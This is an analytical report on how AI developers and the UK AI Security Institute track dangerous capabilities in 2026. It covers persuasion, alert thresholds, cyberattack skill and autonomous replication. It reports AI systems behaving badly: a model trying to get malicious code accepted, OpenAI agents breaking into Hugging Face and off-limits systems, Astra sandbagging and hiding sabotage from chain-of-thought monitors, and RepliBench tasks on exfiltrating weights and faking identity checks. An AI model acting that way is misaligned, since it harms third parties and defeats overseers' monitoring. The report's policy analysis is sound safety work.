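Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which somebody argued with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave each of 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second group had a normal chatbot, and the third had a normal chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

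The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an open attempt at persuasion.

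That seems right for the typical user and the typical political topic. Part of the explanation may be that most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If so, covert influence might work better on subjects they raise every day. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, found a much larger effect among 50 data analysis specialists who used an AI agent to decide whether a policy should continue. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the specialists didn't know it had been assigned a preference. They chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when they later explained their choices.

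The specialists had asked the agent for help with the decision it was steering, and may have deferred to it without being persuaded. Nobody was harmed, because both options were reasonable. But OpenAI and Google focus on bad actors misusing a model when they describe the risk. An assistant that slightly favored one option across thousands of professional decisions would not look like an influence operation to anyone monitoring for one.

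### The distance to severe harm

No experiment described here measured severe harm or anything near it. To cause thousands of deaths or steal an election through persuasion, an attacker would have to reach a very large number of people, hold their attention, change their minds for long enough to matter, and get them to act. The experiments show that an AI can change minds during a conversation, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. The case for reach and duration looks weak. Tadepalli argues that if persuasion in the laboratory carried over to the real world, political campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it to visible effect, and finds no evidence that they are.

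The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to see. A one-point shift in opinion could also decide a close election if a popular chatbot pushed all its users the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that model suppliers could gain this sort of power by choosing which positions their models will argue for. OpenAI's rules for customers would do little to stop a supplier from abusing its own position.

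Persuasion may do more damage as one step in another kind of attack. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident from that summer in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge took unauthorised actions, including trying to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Such an attack needs to persuade only one person once, so the rapid fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured offers no protection.

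### What the companies disagree about

The companies largely agree on the facts. Anthropic said persuasion was not well enough understood, Google calls research on severe harm from manipulation "nascent", and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Google and OpenAI both expect society to provide some of the defence.

The two laboratories differ on severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measures it in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, while Google's threshold for manipulation includes no figure. But this difference can't fully explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added it. In its governance document, OpenAI used a far lower bar for severe harm and listed manipulation, but still set no levels for it and did not commit to testing for it before release.

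Google and OpenAI disagree mainly about who should act, and when. Google makes the developer responsible for checking a new frontier model before its first release. OpenAI prefers to look for misuse afterwards and leaves more to lawmakers and industry bodies. Monitoring is probably the better way to catch an organised influence campaign, but developers can also usefully change the model itself. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them.

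On present evidence, OpenAI was right that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm, but it should have included persuasion in the research tier. Akbulut and colleagues have shown that a company can measure manipulation in thousands of people, though it could hardly do so for every release. A large annual study, with repeated conversations and a follow-up months later, would cost less than testing every release. It would also test how long the effects last, which is one of the weaker points in the case that persuasion leads to severe harm.

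## How often to test again: Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Once a capability is on the watch list, a team has to decide how long it can rely on its last test. A yearly study may be enough for persuasion, but it would be much too slow for an ability that doubles every few months. Google DeepMind handles this with an *alert threshold*, set below the capability threshold so that a warning comes before a model reaches the dangerous level.

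The rules are in version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026. It is the newest of the four versions Google DeepMind lists, and no later one seems to have appeared by early December.

### From a danger to a test

Google's staff first consider a wide range of risks, using internal expertise and outside research, and pick the areas where serious harm seems most likely. There are currently four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment, which includes models that act against their developers' wishes.

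Google DeepMind's staff then work out how the harm could happen. For cyberattacks, they studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Experts estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of that cost AI might remove. Google uses such scenarios to define a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the minimum set of abilities that a model without safeguards would need to cause severe harm.

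"Early warning evaluations" test how close a model is to a CCL. Google runs them before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, but it may skip them for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Two lower levels come before or alongside the CCL.

| Level | What it marks | Where Google uses it | What Google does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment | Below the CCLs | Studies how close the model is and prepares a response plan |
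| Tracked Capability Level (TCL) | A model without safeguards could cause significant but not severe harm | CBRN weapons; stealth and situational awareness | Adds proportionate safeguards where needed and assesses the remaining risk |
| CCL | A model without safeguards could cause severe harm | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research | Adds safeguards and writes a safety case before release |

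Google added TCLs in version 3.1. An alert threshold is a forecast about the next few months, while a TCL marks harm that a model could already do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the addition because Google had previously tied most of its required safeguards to severe harm. But the review points out that Google doesn't explain how it distinguishes "significant" harm from "severe" harm.

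The TCL for stealth and situational awareness is even vaguer. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. According to the GovAI review, this is arguably the most important TCL, and it is unclear which tests would show whether a model has reached it. Google promises "periodic" risk assessments for a model at this level but doesn't specify how often it will do them.

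### The cheap check

A company may release many versions of one model, and a full assessment of each would take up most of its testers' time. Google therefore runs a quicker check when a version finishes post-training, the later stage of training that shapes its responses. Staff look at the version's origin, its size, the kinds of input it accepts and its scores on general benchmarks. They may add short, automated forms of the early warning evaluations.

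A full assessment follows if the version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk.

For this check, Google sensibly compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment. If it compared each version only with its predecessor, five successive improvements of 15% might each look minor, yet together they would double the model's ability.

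The framework's weak point is its reliance on general benchmarks. Extra training on virology might hardly change a model's scores in mathematics and coding. The short danger-specific tests would probably catch this, but the framework makes them optional. Google also gives no figure for a "material" increase, so an outsider can't tell whether it should have repeated an assessment.

Google DeepMind used the check on Gemini 3 Pro. It ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of the model and a limited set on the final one, then decided it didn't need to repeat the rest. That seems reasonable, because the limited set tested for the danger in question.

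### How big the margin should be

Google says it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than their CCLs, but gives no formula for the distance between them. A rough calculation, using only assumed inputs, suggests that the distance may need to be large.

Suppose that a measured ability doubles every 4 months and that full tests come every 6 months. Between two tests the ability can grow by a factor of

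2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

A model that scores just below the alert threshold today must not pass the CCL before the next test, so the threshold has to be set at 1/2.8, or about 35%, of the CCL. If better elicitation could raise the model's measured ability by a further factor of 1.5, the total factor becomes 2.8 × 1.5 ≈ 4.2, and the threshold falls to about 24% of the CCL.

| Months between tests | Months to double | Alert, no elicitation gain | Alert, elicitation gain of 1.5 |
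|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 59% | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 35% | 24% |
| 6 | 2 | 12.5% | 8% |
| 12 | 4 | 12.5% | 8% |

In the worst case, a model is already at the CCL when a test triggers the alert, so even these margins leave no time to respond. If safeguards take two months to prepare, the growth factor becomes 2^(8/4) = 4, and with the elicitation gain the alert threshold drops to about 17%.

The elicitation factor may be the least reliable input. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, a higher token cap alone made a sevenfold difference. A factor that large would lower the alert threshold to 5% of the CCL, where it might go off for models that pose little danger. It would be better to do more elicitation during the test so that the factor can be smaller.

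This factor also depends on the danger. Google thinks other people may work much harder than its testers to get harmful help from a model, but it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than Google at using AI for AI research. An alert for AI research could therefore be set closer to 35% than to 24%. Google can also check whether its own research is speeding up.

The calculation works only for a measure that can keep doubling, such as the length of task a model can complete; a test score of 60% can't double. The smooth trend also predicts poorly when a developer changes its training method, or when an attack needs many steps and fails if any one of them fails. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right 70% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. If it improves by roughly a third on each step, to 95%, it completes the attack about 60% of the time, or about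 twenty times as often.

### Two older rules

Other companies have tied re-testing to a model's growth instead of its scores. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for testing at every doubling of effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months of improvements in drawing out a model's capabilities had accumulated.

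A model whose effective compute grew 16-fold would have triggered four rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and two under Anthropic's. If ability grew exactly in line with effective compute, OpenAI could have set its alerts at 50% of the threshold and Anthropic at 25%, before any allowance for elicitation. That assumption about growth is generous.

A developer can plan tests around compute because it knows roughly when a training run will pass the next doubling, and it can test before anyone uses the model. But compute doesn't change when somebody finds a better way to prompt a finished model or gives it better tools. Anthropic's six-month clause covered those improvements, though it also required some tests that would find nothing new.

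Google's framework bases retesting on what a model can do, rather than on a compute multiple or a fixed number of months. Capability is more relevant than either, but a model that nobody retrains may never trigger the check. Google could easily add a maximum gap of, say, six months between full assessments of any model still in use.

### Which alerts went off

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Google launched it in late March 2025, and two weeks later Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not published the safety report that should have accompanied it. Google can act on an alert without publishing anything, but outsiders couldn't check what it had found or done.

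In August, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which works on several lines of reasoning at once. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the company ran the full evaluations because of "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models it had already tested. The cyber alert was still on, and Google was testing cyber ability more often.

Deep Think also set off the CBRN alert, and Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself. It released the model with extra safeguards, including misuse monitoring and restrictions on abusive accounts, and wrote an internal safety case for them. Later analysis found that the model had not reached the CCL. This is the best example of the system working as intended, because the safeguards were in place while Google was still unsure.

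Deep Think had solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's main cyber benchmark. By November, according to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11, although it completed none of the 13 challenges in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. According to the model card for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted by the policy-analysis site ConductAtlas, the newer model's cyber ability had increased further, but it also reached only the alert threshold.

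The cyber alert was therefore on for at least four models in a row. Under the assumptions used earlier, an alert at 24% would come about eight months before the CCL if elicitation didn't improve, and Gemini 3 Pro launched roughly eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either the ability grew more slowly than assumed or Google had set the alert below 24%. An early alert does little harm by itself, but one that stays on can't show that the danger has increased, so a second alert closer to the CCL would help.

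The CBRN alert went off for Deep Think but not for Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model. Google revised its framework between the two. To reach the old CCL, a model had to give someone with few resources significant help, enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. The new CCL requires additional expected harm on a severe scale, a standard Google DeepMind considers better calibrated to the real world.

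The gap between biology test scores and laboratory work is a fair reason for the revision. Still, Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Neither result suggests that it knew less than Deep Think. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place, so the change probably made little practical difference. But when a company redefines a threshold, it should rate the next model under both definitions so readers can see whether the model changed or only the definition did.

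Google was more cautious with its next generation. On 30 September 2026, it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026) and gave it first to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). A month later, it gave defenders early access to another model (Constantin, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, 2026). A restricted release does not by itself mean that a model has crossed a CCL.

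Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments against the new TCLs as well as the CCLs. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

### Sudden gains

Any schedule can fail if an ability jumps between tests. A margin of four or five times would have been too small for the jump in Firefox attacks from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. A low-effort check based on general benchmarks might have detected the jump, because the new model had also improved more broadly, but it would have given little idea of the jump's size.

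Google says it may run early warning evaluations more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress makes its safety buffer too small. In the calculation above, if the doubling time fell from 4 months to 2, Google would have to test every 3 months instead of every 6 to keep the alert at 35%. It could do this for one capability at a time. Between August and November 2025, the cyber scores rose sharply, while the scores for stealth and situational awareness stayed at 1 of 4 and 3 of 11 challenges.

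The provision is useful when progress speeds up over several models. It is much less useful against a single large jump, because the team discovers the speedup only when it runs the test that finds the jump. In that case, the main protection is a full assessment of every new frontier model before anyone can do damage with it.

Google firmly commits to running that assessment before a model's first external release. It says it also manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", which leaves more room for a model to be used inside the company before anyone has fully tested it. An unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems. Google could close most of this gap by requiring the full assessment before staff give a new model long tasks, internet access or control over important software.

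## Cyberattack capability: a risk that was on the lists

By the middle of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all listed cyberattack as a capability to monitor. In 2026, models became so good at it that Anthropic withheld one from the public and OpenAI delayed another. An OpenAI model also broke into another company's systems that year. Because the companies had anticipated the danger, these events are a good test of what listing a capability achieves.

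### Anthropic's second list

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had one list that set thresholds and required safeguards for capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction and AI research. A second list, where persuasion might have gone, contained only cyber operations. Anthropic defined the cyber capability as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance by finding chains of unknown software flaws, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. The examples did not include codebreaking, where AI later found real weaknesses.

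Anthropic said it hadn't set a threshold because it didn't yet know what level of skill would be dangerous or which safeguards would suit that level. It also thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, because the same skills help defenders. This second reason applies much better to cyberattacks than to most other dangers, since a programmer who finds a flaw can fix it, while very few people have a defensive use for instructions for making nerve gas.

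Instead of setting a threshold, Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release, record notable results, and consider giving access in tiers or phases. It hoped to publish updates about every six months and aimed to set a threshold in a later version of the policy. To set priorities for both lists, it drew on research reports it had commissioned, domain experts, expert forecasters, public research, other companies in the Frontier Model Forum, and internal discussions. This is a good range of sources, but the policy doesn't include the forecasters' predictions, so a reader can't tell whether they expected anything like the events of 2026.

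The later version never set the threshold. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is apparently still the latest, has a table of four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains. The table leaves out cyber operations, and the second list is gone from the policy. Anthropic gives no reason in the policy or its change log. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic wants to keep it focused on the ones it prioritises most. Perhaps it judged that most cyberattacks would not be that severe.

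The list seems to have disappeared in the complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, because the change log has no entries about cyber for the smaller revisions since. Anthropic's staff first got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the same day.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs in training led Anthropic to expect a model with very strong general capabilities, and for the first time the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. There is less evidence that it expected the cyber skills. In the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic calls them "a striking leap" and mentions no forecast of them. The skills came from general improvements, so a company that monitors only its cybersecurity training could miss the main source of cyber ability.

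The existing tests soon became too easy for the model. Anthropic gave it 35 challenges from Cybench, a public cybersecurity benchmark, and it solved every one on all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither result would obviously justify withholding a model. The alarming evidence came when the model searched current software and found thousands of serious flaws that the developers didn't know about. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

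Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was less worried about the model finding flaws than about it turning them into exploits (working ways to abuse them) and combining these into complete attacks. If the company had relied on its old benchmarks, it would have come close to the third kind of miss described earlier, in which a test produces a reassuringly low number. That kind of miss happens when weak elicitation hides ability that the test could have shown. These benchmarks would have failed because they were too easy to show the ability at all.

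On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, on the condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company also committed up to $100 million in free use. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals.

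This closely resembled the tiered or phased access that Anthropic had said in 2025 it would consider, although the list containing that plan was gone by then. Anthropic concluded under the policy's four headings that catastrophic risk remained low, and it explained in a system card footnote that the policy's requirements were not the reason it withheld the model. None of the four kinds of miss applies, because Anthropic measured the ability and acted on it before release. But it acted at its own discretion, since the policy would have allowed it to release the model.

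Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis of the public evidence, suggests that the model's cyber capabilities did improve sharply, but unevenly. The model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at developing exploits (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Its lead at finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic's free credits had also paid for far more searching. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. "Cyber" is probably too broad for a single entry on a watch list, because finding flaws and developing exploits can advance at such different speeds.

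### The AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute had been measuring cyber ability since 2023, so it could compare the new models with a trend. It again measures the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, managed tasks that would take an expert about 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and had revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026.

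Others found similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from data on software tasks collected by METR, a research non-profit. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested models against ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The last column of the table shows how much longer the tasks would become in a year at each rate.

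| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

This difference matters for planning. Under the simple calculation used earlier for Google's alert thresholds, a company that tests every six months would set its alert at 59% of the capability threshold using AISI's November figure, and at 41% using the February figure.

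Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially beat both of AISI's trends. AISI can't say precisely by how much, because its tests were too short. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time under AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time.

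The institute also has two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The first, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

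AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A developer that had tested only the first version would have underestimated the abilities of the model it was about to give its partners, which is a good reason to repeat tests on the final version. Neither range had defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

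AISI was right about the direction of the trend, but both of its estimates of the speed were too low. AISI says its curve is not a prediction, so it would be unfair to call these estimates failed forecasts. Still, it tracks the trend to help governments prepare, and a government that had prepared for the November rate would have been well behind by April.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI was measuring a capability on its list, as its framework requires, and the test itself caused the harm.

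OpenAI already monitored its models for dangerous behaviour, but it couldn't watch everything equally closely, so it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. This was the internal use of frontier models and the largest runs of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that this monitoring did not cover all the runs in which models used tools. It did not say whether the test that went wrong was one of the uncovered runs, though the changes it made afterwards suggest that it was.

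The choice seemed a reasonable way to prioritize, because models in internal use can reach sensitive systems, while testers normally try to isolate a hacking test from the outside world. But in a hacking test, testers also instruct a model to attack something, give it the tools to do so, and may switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. According to OpenAI, later testing indicated that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, so in this respect the test was more dangerous than ordinary use.

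OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The new system also uses triage, with lightweight detectors checking every token and more compute-intensive automated investigators examining whatever looks suspicious. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work.

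This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model inference that OpenAI monitors. Over a year, that equals about ten weeks of the monitored work. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. The computing power and the delays aren't directly comparable, but avoiding one such two-week pause a year would probably not be enough to justify the monitoring. The better justification is the harm to other people that monitoring might prevent, which a company would tend to undervalue if it considered only the effects on itself.

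OpenAI knew how capable its models were because it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at the High threshold in cybersecurity. But it had not yet secured its own tests to match, so the incident is partly a case of the fourth kind of miss, *seen but not acted on*. It is also partly a case of *listed but not measured*, because OpenAI had tested whether its models could break into systems but did not build a test of whether they would attack off-limits ones until after the incident. In simulations of this kind without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

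### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the next threshold, Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

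A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI responded to its uncertainty by tightening security around Astra, pausing any internal work that didn't meet the new standard, and extending monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

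More evidence followed over the next few weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws in browser software. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways through the defences of both.

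OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

The rating was a matter of judgement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's threshold refers to "hardened" systems but gives no test for how hardened they must be, so both findings could be correct. OpenAI was right to choose the more cautious reading, because underrating the model could have done far more damage than a few weeks of delay.

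Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of a list working as intended. OpenAI had listed cyberattack capability, tested for it, improved the test when the first result looked doubtful, and changed its plans because of what it found, so none of the four kinds of miss applies.

The problem was that the safeguards came late. OpenAI's framework requires them while a Critical model is being developed as well as at release. But on 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold because the company had not finished moving them to secure environments. Pausing them was right, but the environments should have been ready.

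One of the new safeguards also has a weakness that better hacking tests would not reveal. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform in tests) without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI classes sandbagging and undermining safeguards as Research Categories, which it tracks less closely than cyberattack capability, even though both could weaken this safeguard against cyberattacks.

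### Early warning, late preparation

There is a good case that the lists worked. Both companies knew what to test for, recognised a dangerous result and restricted access before the public could use the ability freely. OpenAI warned the public within days of its first worrying results, which would have been much harder if it had first had to argue about what counted as dangerous. Anthropic said its restrictions would give the software industry time to prepare, and the software developer Willison (2026) supported them in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws, which is evidence that they used that time.

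But the industry needed the time because it was far behind on fixing flaws. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* cites Anthropic's figure that developers had not yet fixed 99% of the flaws when the company announced the model. Restricting one company's model could also delay the danger only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for limited release. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions, were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders on cyber in 2025. AISI later measured smaller gaps, but warned that this might not hold for the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

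On balance, the second view is more convincing. The lists helped companies decide whether to release a model, which is a single event that a company controls. They did much less to prepare anyone for the months before release, when staff were already training and testing the model, or to get the world's software fixed. Anthropic spent a year without setting the threshold it had aimed for, and OpenAI secured its tests only after one of them had harmed another company.

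It is also hard to say how much the lists helped. Anthropic responded strongly to Mythos Preview after removing cyber from its policy, so a good testing team and willing leaders may matter more than a formal entry. But the earlier entry may be part of why Anthropic had such a team and a plan for phased access. A written commitment matters most when a company's leaders would rather not act, and Anthropic's leaders did not need persuading in April.

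A threshold would help more if reaching it obliged a company to start preparing for the next one. OpenAI had only six months between its first High model and its first warning about Critical. At AISI's February rate, the length of task a model can complete grows about 2.4 times in that period. OpenAI could have begun building its isolated test environments in February, when it already knew that its framework would require stronger protection at the next level.

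## How governments choose: the UK AI Security Institute and others

A company's watch list mostly covers its own models. A government can test models from many companies, has secret knowledge about weapons and attacks, and has to deal with harms that no single company has much reason to follow. But it still can't test everything, and even the UK's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, concentrates on a handful of areas.

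### How AISI sets its priorities

AISI gave its reasons in May 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, three considerations raise a risk's priority:

- The risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security.
- The most advanced AI makes it particularly worse.
- A government-backed research body is best placed to deliver the solutions.

AISI's three criteria are looser than OpenAI's five. AISI doesn't say that a risk must satisfy all three, and it doesn't require a risk to be measurable. In 2025 it added societal resilience as a new area while still working out how to collect the data.

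The third consideration is whether somebody else would do the work anyway, which the simple formula for the value of monitoring left out. A test that Anthropic already runs well is worth less to AISI than one that needs help from the intelligence services.

The agenda contains six risk areas:

1. *Cyber misuse*, meaning malicious activity on or through computer systems.
2. *Dual-use science*, meaning scientific skills that are useful but open to misuse. AISI withholds the details of this work.
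3. *Criminal misuse*, meaning help with a range of other crimes.
4. *Autonomous systems*, meaning AI that escapes control or does harm without meaningful human oversight.
5. *Societal resilience*, meaning risks that arise as AI spreads through the economy and society.
6. *Human influence*, meaning manipulation, persuasion, deception and influence that people don't notice.

The list was different in 2023, when the body was called the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described four areas for early testing: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harms to privacy.

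In February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Bias is not among the six areas. The government had changed its view of the institute's purpose and cited no finding that models had become less biased.

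AISI was also moving toward adding child sexual abuse material to the list. Its agenda describes this as an emerging area in which it was exploring ways to help, and by December 2025 it had published its approach. The subject doesn't fit the second consideration neatly, because offenders don't need the most advanced model to make such images, and AISI is also concerned about open-source models. It fits the third very well, since most outside researchers could not lawfully create or keep the material that a thorough test might produce.

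### From a worry to a set of tests

"AI might escape our control" is too vague to test, so AISI starts by mapping how it could happen, using methods from nuclear power and aviation. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers begin with an accident and work backwards through everything that would have to go wrong. AISI also asks developers which controls they use now and expect to use later, then looks for abilities that would defeat those controls.

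AISI then splits each worrying ability into smaller ones and draws them as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from an ability to the abilities it depends on and never loop back. Testers keep splitting until each ability at the bottom is small enough to test.

Autonomous replication is the best public example. *RepliBench*, a benchmark the AI Security Institute (AISI) released in April 2025, divides it into four abilities. AISI built mock websites, payment services and computer networks so that models could attempt the benchmark's tasks safely.

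| Ability | Example of a test | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model's weights (the files that make up the model) | Copy weights to another server despite security measures | Models struggled with the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining money or computing power | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check with a fabricated ID | Models handled cloud services and cryptocurrency well, but all failed the identity check |
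| Replicating onto new computers | Install a working copy that can then install another | Models struggled |
| Persisting there | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Models struggled to set up robust, lasting copies from scratch |

The benchmark has 20 groups of tests. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. AISI tested seven frontier models, and the best one scored over 50% on 15 of the groups, or on 9 when given only the hardest versions.

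Those scores are generous because AISI counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds at a task only 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of being counted as solving it (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). This way of counting is reasonable when a single success could do damage, but less suitable if the first failed attempt would alert somebody.

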